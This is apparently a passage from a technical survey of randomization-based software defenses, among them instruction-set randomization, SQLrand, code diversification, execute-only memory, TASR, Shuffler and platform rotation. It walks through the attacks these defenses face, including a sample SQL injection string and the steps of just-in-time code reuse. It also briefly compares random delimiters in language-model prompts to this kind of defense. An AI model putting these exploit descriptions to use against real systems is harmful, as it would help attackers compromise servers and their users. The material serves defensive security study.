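Evans and colleagues therefore judged that redrawing the key every 50 or 100 guesses would be ineffective. They reported that redrawing XOR keys ten times a second slowed programs by 14 percent on average. At that rate, an attacker making 24 guesses a second would get two or three guesses at each key, too few to guess even four bytes. Redrawing only after crashes would slow programs less, but an attacker may find a way to probe without causing crashes.

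Combining instruction-set randomization with ASLR makes piecewise guessing harder. If either the address or the key byte is wrong, the server crashes, and the attacker can't tell which one was wrong. With 24 unknown address bits, guessing the first key byte requires searching 32 bits (24 + 8) instead of 8. If the address leaks, the search is only 8 bits again.

### Why the method saw little use

Non-executable memory, which keeps writable pages from running as code, stops the same attacks with less overhead. It has no key to guess or leak, and programs need no emulator. Barrantes and colleagues pointed out that a system-wide ban on running code from writable memory would stop Java's runtime system, which writes machine code into memory as it works. RISE could protect some programs and leave Java alone, but Java would then be unprotected.

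Attackers also moved to code reuse, which runs the program's own instructions in an order the attacker chooses. *Reasoning about Probabilistic Defense Mechanisms against Remote Attacks* (2017) explains that these instructions are already encoded with the right key, so the processor decodes them correctly. Both founding papers had said that their method didn't cover such attacks. Non-executable memory doesn't stop them either, so a system that already had it gained little by adding instruction-set randomization. *Execution Integrity with In-Place Encryption* (2017) says the method lost its appeal because of these two developments.

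### Stronger keys and faster hardware

Later versions fixed several of the early faults. Evans and colleagues describe one that replaces XOR with AES, a standard cipher, and encrypts code in 16-byte blocks. The piecewise attack relied on working out the key from a decoded instruction, which this version prevents. It ran a standard set of test programs 17 percent slower than normal.

Portokalidis and Keromytis designed the system in *Fast and Practical Instruction-Set Randomization for Commodity Systems* to be fast and to work with software already in use. It is built on an Intel tool for modifying programs as they run, and it can handle shared libraries. It doesn't prevent a compromised program from reading memory, so an information leak can expose the key.

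Hardware support nearly eliminated the slowdown. *Execution Integrity with In-Place Encryption* reports an average overhead of 1.5 percent for one such system, ASIST, with little added circuitry. But manufacturers would have to build that circuitry into their processors. *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2020) describes an attempt to avoid this by changing microcode, the updatable internal program that defines what instructions do, in existing processors. The overhead averaged 2.5 times across five small examples. The researchers consider this the worst case because every instruction in the examples used the new encoding.

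None of these changes in speed or key strength stops code reuse. For that, the microcode design relies on a separate defense that rearranges the program's code. *Execution Integrity with In-Place Encryption* introduces Scylla, whose encryption also protects against code reuse by hiding the code's layout and restricting the order in which it can run.

In *Global ISR*, Portokalidis and Keromytis proposed also using the method against malicious program files. The Stuxnet worm placed such files on its victims' disks and started them, which defenses against buffer overflows don't prevent. If every layer of a system ran only encoded software, a file without the right encoding would fail too.

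### Randomizing database queries

Barrantes and colleagues thought the method could work wherever a defender can tell code from data, identify all the trusted code, and randomize only that code. JavaScript in a web browser is a poor candidate because the legitimate code also arrives from the network. Database queries are a better candidate because a website's programmers write the commands and visitors supply the data, although the two reach the database as one string. Prompts for language models similarly mix instructions and data, and some defenses use random delimiters.

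Suppose a login page inserts what a visitor types into this query:

select * from users where name = '...' and password = '...'

An attacker enters `' or 1=1; --` as the name. The quotation mark closes the name field, `1=1` is always true, and the two hyphens turn the password check into a comment. The database returns its users, and the site lets the attacker in.

*SQLrand*, by Boyd and Keromytis, adds a secret number to each SQL keyword that the programmer wrote. With the key 123, a query begins "select123 * from123 users where123". A proxy between the website and the database checks the keywords, removes the numbers and passes the query on. An "or" injected by an attacker lacks the number, so the proxy rejects the whole query before any of it runs. Under instruction-set randomization for machine code, by contrast, injected code runs as nonsense before it fails.

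The proxy blocked the attacks that Boyd and Keromytis tried on their own sample program and on two real web applications, phpBB and PHP-Nuke. It added an average of 0.18 to 0.32 milliseconds per query, depending on the number of users, and at most 6.5 milliseconds.

The phpBB test also exposed the key. When a query returned no records, phpBB displayed the query on the page, including the key. The first attack failed, but an attacker could have copied the key into a second one. The proxy kept the key out of the database's error messages, but it couldn't stop phpBB from printing its own query.

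SQLrand also requires programmers to mark the keywords in their queries, with the help of a conversion tool. *AutoRand* (Perkins, Eikenberry and colleagues, 2016) removes this step for Java applications by automatically randomizing the keywords in the compiled program.

Many databases also let a program send the query template first and the visitor's values afterwards, so the database never reads the values as commands. Like non-executable memory, this separates commands from data without needing a secret. Boyd and Keromytis thought this method worked less well for sites that assemble a different query for each request, and they designed SQLrand to cover those queries too.

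## Giving every copy of a program different code

Software diversification gives each copy of a program different machine code. This can hinder code-reuse attacks, which instruction-set randomization doesn't stop, because a list of gadget addresses from one copy is wrong for another.

The idea is older than ASLR. In 1993, Cohen's *Operating System Protection Through Program Evolution* blamed the success of many attacks on "the static nature of defense, and the dynamic nature of attack". Cohen assumed that an attacker with full access to a machine could eventually get past any protection built into its software, so he argued that defenders should make attacks take more effort than they are worth. He proposed doing this by automatically generating many equivalent versions of a program.

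Four years later Stephanie Forrest, Anil Somayaji and David Ackley argued that computers are more alike than they need to be. A program written in a high-level language has many possible translations into machine code, and users don't all need the same one. Varying the translation would make intrusions harder to repeat, even those that exploit undiscovered flaws. Forrest and her colleagues tested one variation, adding random padding to the larger objects on the stack. Homescu, Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Large-scale Automated Software Diversity*, regard this as the first practical use of software diversity for security.

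### Ways to vary the code

A compiler, which translates source code into machine code, makes many choices that don't affect what the program does, such as which register holds a number and which of two unrelated instructions comes first. It normally picks whatever runs fastest. A diversifying compiler makes some of these choices at random.

Other tools make similar changes later, when the linker joins the compiled pieces into one program, when the user installs it, or each time it loads into memory. The table lists each change with one stage at which researchers have applied it and the slowdown they reported. The studies used different test programs, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

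| Change | Example or effect | Stage | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting no-op instructions | Later code moves by a random distance | Compilation | 5% on average |
| Reordering instructions | Two independent steps swap places | Compilation | Up to 9% |
| Substituting instructions and reassigning registers | Negating and subtracting replaces adding | Installation | About 0% |
| Reordering blocks within functions | Extra jumps keep the original sequence | Loading | 4.6% on average |
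| Reordering functions | Each function moves separately | Linking | About 0% |

The first two slowdown figures come from Homescu and colleagues. The others come from the survey by Larsen and colleagues, who consider the test behind the third figure unorthodox. Larsen and colleagues also cite an estimate that a defense must slow programs by less than 5 to 10 percent to be widely adopted. Most of these changes meet that limit.

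Changing the code before distribution is more reliable, because the compiler tracks which bytes are instructions and which are data. A tool that works on a finished program has to infer this, and no method always gets it right. Any code the tool misses stays the same in every copy, and a mistaken change may crash the program. Changing the code at load time, however, lets everyone download the same file and still get new code each time the program starts.

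Homescu and colleagues show how a single no-op can destroy a gadget. In their example, two ordinary instructions occupy four bytes, written here in hexadecimal:

89 11 | 01 C3

The first instruction stores a number in memory and the second adds two registers. If an attacker makes the processor start at the second byte, it reads the same bytes differently:

11 01 | C3

This adds a number to a memory location and then returns, which makes it a gadget. Now suppose that the compiler inserts the no-op 90:

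89 11 | 90 | 01 C3

The program works as before. But a processor that starts at 11 now reads a longer instruction that includes the C3 as part of an address, so the C3 no longer acts as a return.

### How many gadgets survive

Homescu and colleagues inserted a no-op before each instruction with a fixed probability and measured the effect on a standard set of test programs. At a probability of one half, the programs ran between 1 and 23 percent slower, and their files grew by 4 to 23 percent. At a probability of one, the worst slowdown was 40 percent.

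A gadget counted as surviving if the original program and the variant had equivalent gadgets at the same position. With a no-op before every instruction, fewer than 4 percent of gadgets survived overall, and fewer than 1 percent in all but two programs. Half as many no-ops gave almost the same result.

Attackers can also collect several variants and look for shared gadgets, so Homescu and colleagues built 30 variants of each program at each no-op probability and compared them. The most persistent gadgets were at the very beginning and end of the program, in standard start-up and shutdown code that the compiler had copied in unchanged. Variants were also too similar at both extremes of probability. At 1 percent, little code moved, and at 100 percent, every variant had a no-op in every possible place, so only the type of no-op differed. In the largest test program, about 26 percent worked best.

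Entropy alone would have been a misleading measure here. A compiler could insert a random number of no-ops, up to a million, directly before a gadget. This would add about 20 bits of entropy, but an attacker who jumped to the gadget's old address would land among the no-ops and run through them to the gadget.

The protection from scattered no-ops depends on how many gadgets the attack needs. Homescu and colleagues choose among five no-ops, one of which is one byte long and the rest two. With a probability of one half, 1,000 instructions of preceding code move a gadget by an average of

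1,000 × 0.5 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2) = 900 bytes.

The actual distance is usually within 60 bytes of this average, so the attacker's best single guess is right about one time in 75. If an attack needs four gadgets, each 1,000 instructions after the last, all four guesses are right about once in

75^4 ≈ 32 million

tries. If the attacker can test each guess separately, a few hundred tries are enough, as in the piecewise attacks on canaries and instruction keys.

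### Reading the new code during the attack

Researchers expected this finer randomization to withstand the single leaked address that defeats ordinary ASLR, because the distances inside a library now vary too. Snow, Monrose and colleagues pointed out in *Just-In-Time Code Reuse* (2013) that many attackers can use the same leak more than once, which lets them find the gadgets by reading the victim's code instead of guessing.

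Their attack runs as a script inside the target program, for example as JavaScript on a web page. It needs a flaw that lets the script read memory at addresses of its choice, and one pointer to some piece of code. It then goes through these steps:

1. The pointer shows that a certain page of memory contains code. The script can read all 4,096 bytes of that page without causing a crash.
2. The script decodes the page's instructions. Some of them are calls and jumps to code on other pages, which reveal where those pages are.
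3. The script reads the new pages in the same way and continues until it has enough code.
4. It searches the collected code for gadgets and for the addresses of useful operating system functions.
5. A small compiler inside the script builds the attack out of whatever gadgets this particular copy contains. The script then hijacks the program and runs the result.

Snow and colleagues tried this on Internet Explorer 8 and 10. Each attack opened the Windows calculator, the usual harmless way to show that an attack works. For version 8, they used a real flaw from 2012. They knew of no public exploit for version 10, so they attacked a browser plugin they had written with deliberate flaws.

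| Target | How the script read memory | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 8, Windows 7 | Real flaw | 22.5 |
| Internet Explorer 10, Windows 8 | Text-formatting flaw in the plugin | 15.4 |
| Internet Explorer 10, Windows 8 | Direct read function in the plugin | 2.3 |

Most of the difference came from reading speed. The script read 3.3 pages a second in the first test and 84 in the last. In the first test, it needed only 50 pages to find all its gadgets.

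Windows didn't randomize code this finely, so these three tests show that the method is fast but not that it defeats diversified code. To test it against diversified code, Snow and colleagues ran a diversification tool on several applications, but the altered applications crashed. They then ran the tool on 52 of the browser's libraries, loaded the altered libraries into a test program and searched a snapshot of its memory. They found slightly more gadgets than in the original libraries, because the changes that destroyed some gadgets created others.

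The fourth step is the least certain. The script recognized calls to operating system functions by fixed patterns of instructions, so a defender could break those patterns by varying the instructions around every such call. Snow and colleagues expected looser matching, like that in antivirus programs, to solve the problem, but they didn't build it.

They also considered re-randomizing the code so often that anything the script had read would be out of date before the script could use it, but judged this too slow to be practical.

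### Code that runs but can't be read

Another defense stops attackers from reading the code. Processors normally let a program read its own code pages as well as run them. With execute-only memory, the processor can still run instructions from a page, but trying to read the page as data causes an error, so the script fails at its first step.

Even when code is unreadable, return addresses and function pointers in ordinary memory still reveal where it is. Readactor, a system by Stephen Crane and colleagues, also hides these locations by replacing each visible code pointer with the address of a "trampoline", a short piece of code that jumps to the real destination. The trampolines are also in execute-only memory, in a random order unrelated to that of the functions, so an attacker who reads a pointer learns where the trampoline is but not where it leads. *R2C* (Berlakovich and Brunthaler, 2023)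 lists Readactor's slowdown as 6.4 percent.

Braden, Crane and colleagues, who worked on mobile devices, likewise concluded that randomizing code is effective only if its layout can't leak.

Two other systems, Heisenbyte and NEAR, let attackers read code but destroy whatever they read, so that it can't run afterwards. Snow and other researchers later showed that an attacker can get around this by reading one copy of the code and running another, since a program often loads the same code more than once.

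Real operating systems also offer ways to read supposedly unreadable code. Rudd, Skowyra and colleagues (2017), in *Address-Oblivious Code Reuse*, describe two on Linux. Disk drives and network cards can access memory without the permission checks that protect code pages. Linux also presents each running program's memory as a file, which the program itself can read regardless of those permissions. An attacker who changes the name of a file that the program is about to open can therefore make it read its own code. Blocking access to such files would break many standard Linux tools.

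### Using a pointer without knowing where it leads

The main attack by Rudd and colleagues works even if execute-only memory has no such gaps. A program must be able to read its own code pointers to use them, so an attacker who can read the program's data can read them too. With Readactor, these pointers lead to trampolines, but calling a trampoline has the same effect as calling the function behind it. The attacker needs to know only which function that is, not where it is in memory.

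To find out which function a protected pointer leads to, the attacker runs an unprotected copy of the same program. There the attacker can see which function pointers are in memory, and where, at a given moment, such as when the program is opening a file. The attacker then makes the victim's server open a file and reads the same part of its memory. The protected pointer in that place must lead to the same function.

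A busy server's memory changes quickly, which makes such comparisons unreliable. Rudd and colleagues solved this by tampering with a lock, a variable that makes one part of a program wait for another. This stopped one thread (a strand of work within the program) in the middle of its task, so they could read its stack through a second thread.

After identifying the pointers, the attacker copies them to places from which the program will call them. Rudd and colleagues ran several functions in a row by using loops already in the program. Servers often keep a list of tasks, each with a function to call and the data to pass to it, and an attacker can change these entries.

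Rudd and colleagues built two such attacks on the web server Nginx and one on Apache, and all three took control of the server. The attacks worked however finely Readactor randomized the code, because they depended on what each function does, which every variant has to preserve. Rudd's co-authors included Crane and others who had worked on Readactor.

Rudd and colleagues concluded that defenders should prefer rules enforced at runtime over more randomization. Control-flow integrity, for example, checks each jump against the destinations that the program's design allows. But one precise version, which the researchers considered as an addition to Readactor, slowed programs by 52 percent on average. Less precise versions may allow a jump that the attacker wants, because it isn't always possible to work out exactly which destinations are legitimate.

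### Randomizing the data as well

Berlakovich and Brunthaler dispute that conclusion. They point out that the attack depends on the layout of the data, though not on that of the code. The attacker has to know where a pointer lies on the stack and where the program keeps the values it passes to a function. Their compiler, R2C, therefore randomizes both code and data.

R2C also adds decoys. Around each real return address it places false ones that look the same, and any attempt to use a false one triggers an alarm. If there are ten decoys, an attacker picks the real address with probability 1/11. Finding four real addresses succeeds with probability

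(1/11)^4 ≈ 0.00007,

or about one in 14,600. The decoys for one call have to stay the same each time the program makes it. If R2C redrew them, an attacker could look at the stack twice and pick out the only address that hadn't changed. Re-randomizing would weaken the defense here.

R2C slowed a standard set of test programs by 6.6 to 8.5 percent and could compile entire web browsers. The design also needs execute-only memory, but the measurements exclude it because the tool Berlakovich and Brunthaler wanted to use for it was incompatible with their system. They expect execute-only memory to add negligible slowdown.

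Rudd and colleagues had considered randomizing the data but doubted that the protection would last, because the program has to read and write its data and an attacker may be able to do the same. R2C makes learning the layout riskier but not impossible. If a server restarts its workers with the same layout, an attacker can overwrite one suspected return address at a time and see whether the worker crashes. Berlakovich and Brunthaler acknowledge this weakness and suggest re-randomizing the layout whenever a worker starts.

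They also acknowledge that R2C protects less well against data-only attacks than specialized defenses do. Data-only attacks change the values a program works with, like the administrator flag in the earlier example, and need no code addresses. Neither different code nor control-flow integrity prevents these attacks, because the program runs its own code in a legitimate order. Randomizing where data is stored can make the right value harder to find, but only until its location leaks.

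### Protecting one machine or a whole population

Diversification can protect a particular machine from an attacker targeting it. It can also stop a single exploit from working on every machine that runs the program. One of these benefits can be much larger than the other.

Suppose 5,000 machines run a program that comes in 1,000 equally common variants, and an attacker has an exploit that works on one variant. If all the machines had that variant, the attacker could take over all 5,000. With random variants, the attacker can expect to take over about five, and any particular machine has one chance in 1,000 of being among them. But the probability that the exploit works on at least one machine is

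1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.993.

Giving every copy of a program different code protects almost all the intended victims of a criminal's mass attack, but it will almost certainly not stop an attacker who needs only one machine somewhere in an organization.

Homescu and colleagues similarly expect diversification to make mass attacks uneconomical, but they accept that an attacker who obtains a victim's own copy can still write an exploit for it. If the vendor creates the variants, each customer's program file must stay secret, and a stolen backup exposes it. If the program changes its code each time it loads, the file reveals nothing useful, but an attacker can still read the code from memory.

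Just-in-time code reuse reduces both benefits. The attacker's script finds the gadget addresses on each victim's machine, so one malicious web page can attack every variant. Diversification still protects the population against exploits with fixed addresses, such as the one the Slammer worm used, and against attackers who can't read memory. Many attackers who target servers can't read it, because they can send requests but can't run a script inside the program.

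Shared weaknesses such as SQL injection also remain, because a compiler has to preserve the program's behavior, including any mistakes in it. Engineers of aircraft software have sometimes had teams write the same program independently, hoping they would make different mistakes. Larsen and colleagues consider this far too expensive for ordinary software.

### Builds, crash reports and patches

Producing the variants is cheap. Homescu and colleagues calculated the cost of compiling a million different copies of the Firefox browser on rented Amazon computers. At April 2013 prices, the cheapest option was $7,020, or about 0.7 cents per copy. To keep the cost down, they did the first stages of compilation once and reused the result, which cut the time per copy by 60 percent. Storing a million copies took 38 terabytes and cost $103 a day.

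Diversification makes crash reports harder to handle. When a program crashes, it can send its developers the address of the instruction that failed, which they use to find the faulty line of source code and count how many users have the same problem. In a diversified population, the same bug produces a different address in every variant.

The developers can solve this by recording the seed, the number from which the compiler derived all its random choices for that copy. With the seed, they can rebuild the user's exact variant and translate the address. But an attacker who has the seed, the source code and the compiler can rebuild it too, so Homescu and colleagues assume that crash reports and downloads stay confidential. A vendor that keeps a database of seeds has to protect it as carefully as the secret layouts.

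Patches cause similar trouble. Vendors usually send everyone the same small file that changes certain bytes of the program, but those bytes are in different places in each copy, so the vendor has to build a separate patch for each one or send the whole program again. In their 2014 survey, Larsen and colleagues found that researchers had paid little attention to crash reports or patches.

Diversification can also make patches safer. Attackers often compare a program before and after an update to find the flaw the vendor repaired, then attack users who haven't installed the update. If the vendor also makes random changes to each release, the repair is hard to find among them. In one system of this kind, the changes slowed programs by 5 to 30 percent.

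Reproducible builds conflict with diversification more directly. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the published source code gets a file identical to the vendor's. Outsiders can then check that nobody has added malicious code to the download. If every customer gets a different file, outsiders have no common file to compare against. A customer could give a checker the seed for one copy, but the checker would then know that copy's layout.

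Randomizing at load time avoids most of these problems. All customers receive the same file, so outsiders can check it, the vendor can digitally sign it, and one patch works for every copy. Addresses in crash reports still need translating. Programs also use more memory, because they can't share one copy of a library if each needs its own version.

### Where it is in use

When Larsen and colleagues wrote their survey, ASLR was the only form of diversification in general use. Homescu and colleagues reported in 2015 that their research system was already building and distributing diversified copies of Firefox. The operating system OpenBSD goes further than ASLR by relinking its main C library in a new random order each time the machine starts. The relinking happens on the user's machine, so OpenBSD can still give everyone the same files.

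Industry has given more support to control-flow integrity, the alternative that Rudd and colleagues favored. Berlakovich and Brunthaler note that it is available in the widely used LLVM compiler and that Microsoft and Intel support it. Rudd and colleagues point out that such enforced rules leave every copy of the program the same, so they don't interfere with signing, distribution or debugging.

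## Programs, platforms and networks that keep changing

Just-in-time code reuse works only if a program's layout stays the same while the attacker reads it. Snow and colleagues thought that changing the layout fast enough to prevent this would slow programs too much, but two research groups later built systems that do it and slow programs only moderately. Other systems move a whole application between operating systems, or keep changing the addresses of machines on a network.

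### What a redraw is worth

In the model of Evans and colleagues, an exploit takes time to run. If the defender draws a new key before the exploit finishes, it fails, even if the attacker had the right key at launch.

Against an attacker who can only guess, redrawing is worth at most about one bit of entropy, as noted earlier. This follows from two averages. If one of N equally likely layouts stays fixed, the right guess is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence, so the average number of guesses is

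(1 + 2 + ... + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2.

If the defender redraws the layout after every guess, the attacker makes one guess and with probability 1 − 1/N is back at the start. The average number of guesses, E, is then

E = 1 + (1 − 1/N) × E, which gives E = N.

The ratio of the two averages is 2N/(N + 1), which is always less than 2. But redrawing does remove the attacker's certainty of success. N different guesses always find a fixed layout, whereas N guesses miss a moving one about 37 percent of the time when N is large.

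Evans and colleagues reach different conclusions for other kinds of attack:

| What the attacker does | Effect of redrawing |
|---|---|
| Avoids the randomized detail, as in SQL injection | None |
| Tricks the program into applying its own secret key to the attack | None |
| Guesses blindly, or uses padding so that more guesses work | At most doubles the average time |
| Reads the secret through a leak and then uses it | May stop the attack if redraws are very frequent |
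| Learns the secret piece by piece | May slow the attack greatly |

Redrawing helps in the last two cases because the attacker's information can expire. Suppose the defender redraws every R seconds, and the attacker needs T seconds from reading an address to completing the attack. If the leak happens at a random moment, the address stays valid long enough with probability

1 − T/R when T is less than R, and 0 otherwise.

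An attacker who needs 0.2 seconds succeeds 80 percent of the time against a layout that changes every second. If the layout changes every 0.25 seconds, the chance falls to 20 percent, and an attacker who can repeat the leak needs five attempts on average. If it changes every 0.2 seconds or faster, no attempt works.

Evans and colleagues estimate that the delay T can be little more than two network round trips, because software can build the exploit automatically from the leaked address.

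### Redrawing between output and input

Bigelow, Hobson and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built TASR, a system that doesn't require choosing an interval between rerandomizations, and described it in *Timely Rerandomization for Mitigating Memory Disclosures* (2015). They point out that an earlier system could rerandomize once a second, which still left a remote attacker enough time to read an address and send an exploit.

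A remote attacker can learn an address only from the program's output, and can use it only when the program next receives input. The defender can't tell which outputs leak an address or which inputs carry an attack, so TASR moves the program's code to a new random location before any input that follows an output. It doesn't move the code while the program computes without communicating.

A modified compiler records where the program keeps code addresses. When it is time to randomize again, the Linux kernel pauses the program and picks new locations for its code, and a temporary helper updates every stored code address. If the helper misses one, the program will probably crash. If it changes a number that only looks like an address, it corrupts the program's data.

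This risk is one reason TASR moves code but not data. C programs often store the address of a piece of data as an ordinary integer, so no tool can always tell which numbers to update. Large programs can also contain millions of data addresses but only hundreds of code addresses.

Bigelow and colleagues tested TASR with the blind attack that Bittau and colleagues had built against nginx. The attack failed in the first of its six stages, where it tried to read a return address one byte at a time. TASR changed the layout between requests, so the collected bytes didn't form a valid address.

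TASR slowed 11 standard test programs by 2.1 percent on average and 10.1 percent at worst. These programs spend most of their time calculating and rarely communicate, so most triggered few redraws. Eight triggered six or fewer, though one triggered 551. The program that slowed the most triggered only two, so the figures mainly reflect the slowdown from bookkeeping rather than from redraws. A busy web server may answer thousands of requests a second, and Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't capture the full slowdown for such a program.

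TASR doesn't protect against a script running inside the program, such as JavaScript in a browser, because the script can read memory without causing any output. TASR also leaves data in place, so an attacker who learns where the program stores a function pointer can make the program use that pointer without knowing its current value, which TASR keeps up to date. Bigelow and colleagues considered this far weaker than an attack with freely chosen gadgets. But Rudd, one of TASR's designers, later led work that took over Nginx and Apache by reusing pointers this way, although those servers ran Readactor, not TASR.

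### Redrawing many times a second

Shuffler (Williams-King, Gobieski and colleagues, 2016) uses a timer to move a program's functions to new random positions every 20 to 50 milliseconds.

Shuffler prepares the next copy of a program's code, with a new layout, in a separate thread while the program runs the current copy. This preparation takes about 15 milliseconds, so if the program had to wait for it every 20 milliseconds, it would spend only a quarter of its time on useful work. Instead, the program pauses only to update the return addresses on its stack, which takes about 0.06 milliseconds in every 20.

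Shuffler replaces each function pointer with an index into a hidden table, so it can update the table instead of searching for every pointer. It also encrypts return addresses. It needs no change to the operating system and works on compiled programs that retain some extra information from the compiler.

Shuffler slowed a standard set of test programs by 14.9 percent when it re-randomized them every 50 milliseconds, more than the 5 to 10 percent that researchers consider acceptable for wide adoption. The early version also broke some C++ error handling and couldn't pause a program if the shuffling fell behind.

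Williams-King and colleagues compared the interval with published just-in-time attacks, which took between 2.3 and 378 seconds. The fastest took 46 times as long as a 50-millisecond interval. They concluded that Shuffler defeats all known code-reuse attacks. Rudd and colleagues published their attack a year later, and Shuffler's indexes look vulnerable to the same approach. An index refers to the same function after every shuffle, so an attacker who copies one can still call that function.

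### How fast an attacker can act

Published attack times may overstate how long an attacker needs, since the researchers weren't trying to finish before a redraw. Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP*, measured the time directly. They wrote their own version of the just-in-time attack and ran it against 17 applications, including nginx and Firefox. It ran on the same machine as the applications, so network delays didn't slow it down. They recorded how long it took to find every type of gadget in four sets.

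| Gadgets the attacker needs | Fastest application (seconds) | Average (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Enough types for any computation | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Ten types common in real exploits | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| A smaller complete set, mostly "move" instructions | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Those in three real exploits (averaged) | 2.1 | 4.8 |

By these figures, a defender has to re-randomize at least every 1.5 seconds. The attacker eventually found the same gadgets whichever code address leaked first, though some addresses led to them sooner.

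A faster search for gadgets could lower the limit considerably. Searching took about 85 percent of the time and reading memory took the rest, so an almost instantaneous search would cut the fastest case from 1.5 seconds to roughly 0.2. Ahmed and colleagues also ignored gadgets that begin in the middle of an instruction, and an attacker who used those might finish sooner. Their limit applies only to attackers who must collect a set of gadgets, not to those who need a single address.

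They also measured Shuffler's slowdown on eight applications and found it was 3 percent with a redraw every second, 5 percent with one every 100 milliseconds and 12 percent with one every 10 milliseconds. Redrawing every second would barely beat the attacks they measured. Redrawing every 100 milliseconds adds only two percentage points of slowdown, and a defender can then stay ahead of an attacker with a much faster search.

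### What has to move, and when

Re-randomizing a system quickly is not enough if the attacker can work from the parts that stay still. *On the Challenges of Effective Movement* (Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues, 2014), also from Lincoln Laboratory, judges moving target defenses by coverage, unpredictability and timeliness, and defines each mathematically. Let D be the part of the system that moves and S the part that stays still.

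- Coverage requires I(D; S) = 0, where I is the mutual information, or the number of bits that knowing one thing reveals about another. The still part must reveal nothing about the moving part, and it must not be enough for an attack by itself.
- Unpredictability requires a large H(D), the entropy of the moving part.
- Timeliness requires that everything the attacker has observed up to now reveals nothing about D at the time the attack takes effect.

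Hobson and colleagues treat coverage as all or nothing. If only a tenth of a company's data matters, a defense that covers 80 percent of the data might miss that tenth, as might one that covers 50 percent. ASLR's coverage is incomplete when a program's main code stays at a fixed address. TASR moves all the code but does not move the data from which attackers can reuse pointers.

They regard poor timing as the greatest flaw in existing defenses. Many designers re-randomize on a timer without working out how long the attack takes. For example, a phone app that gets newly randomized code with each update gives an attacker until the next update to study one copy.

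### Moving an application between platforms

A platform is a machine's hardware together with its operating system. Lincoln Laboratory's Talent system moves a running application between platforms by pausing it, saving its state in a portable format and resuming it on the new platform. An exploit for one operating system may not work on another.

Okhravi, Riordan and Carter (2014), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Dynamic Platform Techniques as a Defensive Mechanism*, tested Talent with up to five operating systems. The application ran on each for 40 to 60 seconds, then moved to another chosen at random. They used two real exploits, one that worked on Gentoo and one on Fedora and CentOS. Neither worked on Debian or FreeBSD. For each number of platforms, they ran 300 trials of 15 minutes and measured how often the attacker controlled the active platform continuously for a given time.

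Adding platforms made an attack less likely to succeed if the attacker needed more than 120 seconds of control, but more likely to succeed if 60 to 120 seconds were enough. The results surprised the researchers so much that they first suspected an error.

Long attacks fail more often because no stay lasts more than 60 seconds, so the attacker needs several vulnerable platforms in a row. When three of the five are vulnerable, the first is vulnerable with probability 3/5. The application then moves to one of the other four, of which two are vulnerable. The probability of two vulnerable platforms in a row is

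3/5 × 2/4 = 0.3,

and the probability of three in a row is half that.

In a companion paper, *Quantitative Analysis of Active Cyber Defenses Based on Temporal Platform Diversity*, Carter, Okhravi and Riordan (2014) concluded that rotating platforms helps against attackers who need to disrupt a service for a long time. But it can make things worse against those who need one quick success, such as a spy who may need only a few seconds to copy a password file.

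Suppose there are five platforms, and the attacker has a working exploit for each with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The probability that at least one is exploitable is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67.

If a defender stays on a single platform, there is a 20 percent chance that the attacker has an exploit for it. Rotating through all five raises the chance that the attacker can exploit at least one to 67 percent, and the attacker can wait for that platform to come up. On average, the application is exploitable 20 percent of the time in both cases. Rotation spreads that time out, which is worse for the defender if the attacker needs only brief access and better if the attacker needs prolonged access.

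| How the defender uses the platforms | What the attacker has to exploit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on one | That platform | 20% |
| Rotates through five | Any one of them | 67% |
| Rotates through five | All of them, one after another | 0.03% |
| Runs five at once and takes a majority vote | At least three | 5.8% |

The last row shows that running the platforms together can protect against a quick attack when rotating through them doesn't. Evans and colleagues describe a version that doesn't need a secret. The defender runs two copies of a program on the same input. One copy uses only addresses that begin with 0, and the other uses only addresses that begin with 1. No address an attacker supplies can be valid in both, so the copies behave differently and a monitor raises the alarm. But the defender has to do all the work twice, and harmless differences, such as the order threads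 run in, can also raise the alarm.

Using fewer platforms can also help. In an example by Carter and colleagues, three of five platforms are vulnerable, and the attacker must control the application for more than half the time to win. If the application spends equal time on all five, the attacker controls it 60 percent of the time and wins. If the defender picks two platforms at random and alternates between them, the attacker wins only if both are vulnerable, which happens in 3 of the 10 possible pairs.

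These calculations assume that a platform stays compromised once the attacker breaks in. Some rotation systems restore each machine from a clean copy before using it again, which removes the attacker's foothold, but the attacker can break in again if the copy has the same flaw.

### Changing network addresses

Address hopping changes machines' network addresses so that an attacker's map of the network goes out of date. Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer note that it can stop a fast-spreading worm that carries a fixed list of targets.

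How often the addresses change also matters. If a network has 65,536 addresses and an attacker can check 100 a second, a complete scan takes about 11 minutes. If the machines change addresses once an hour, most of the resulting list is still correct when the scan ends, but if they change every minute, almost all of it is wrong. But an attacker who strikes each machine as soon as it answers doesn't need a list. Against that attacker, hopping at most doubles the average search for a given machine, the same limit that applies to redrawing a memory layout against blind guesses.

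Ordinary visitors also need the machines' current addresses, which they normally look up in the domain name system, the service that translates names such as example.com into numbers. If attackers can make the same lookup, they get each new address too, so address hopping doesn't hide the machines from them. Hopping also doesn't stop an employee inside the network from opening a malicious email attachment.

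*DESIR* (Sun and Sun, 2016) combines address changes with many decoy machines. If a network has 99 decoys for every real machine, only 1 percent of the answers to a scan come from real machines. Changing a service's address can make it unavailable to legitimate users, a problem the design tries to solve.

Many phones and laptops already change their IPv6 addresses about once a day, mainly to make users harder to track, but servers that the public needs to find usually keep the same address.

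### Choosing a schedule in advance

Defenders can use game theory to choose where and when the system moves. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other learns it before responding. Here the defender commits to a probability of using each platform. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not which platform each draw selects, and prepares the most damaging exploit.

Unlike in the earlier game with k variants, the defender may do best by using some platforms more often than others. Suppose a break-in costs the defender $10,000 on platform A and $5,000 on platform B, and the attacker can prepare only one exploit. If the defender uses each platform half the time, the attacker chooses A and the expected loss is $5,000. If the defender uses A only a third of the time, the expected loss is about $3,300 whichever exploit the attacker prepares.

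The order of platforms can also matter. An attacker who needs to keep control for a long time benefits when one exploit works on two platforms in a row, so the defender should avoid moving to a platform similar to the current one. Carter and colleagues used game theory to choose the order of their five operating systems and showed that favoring some moves over others can protect better than picking the next system with equal probability.

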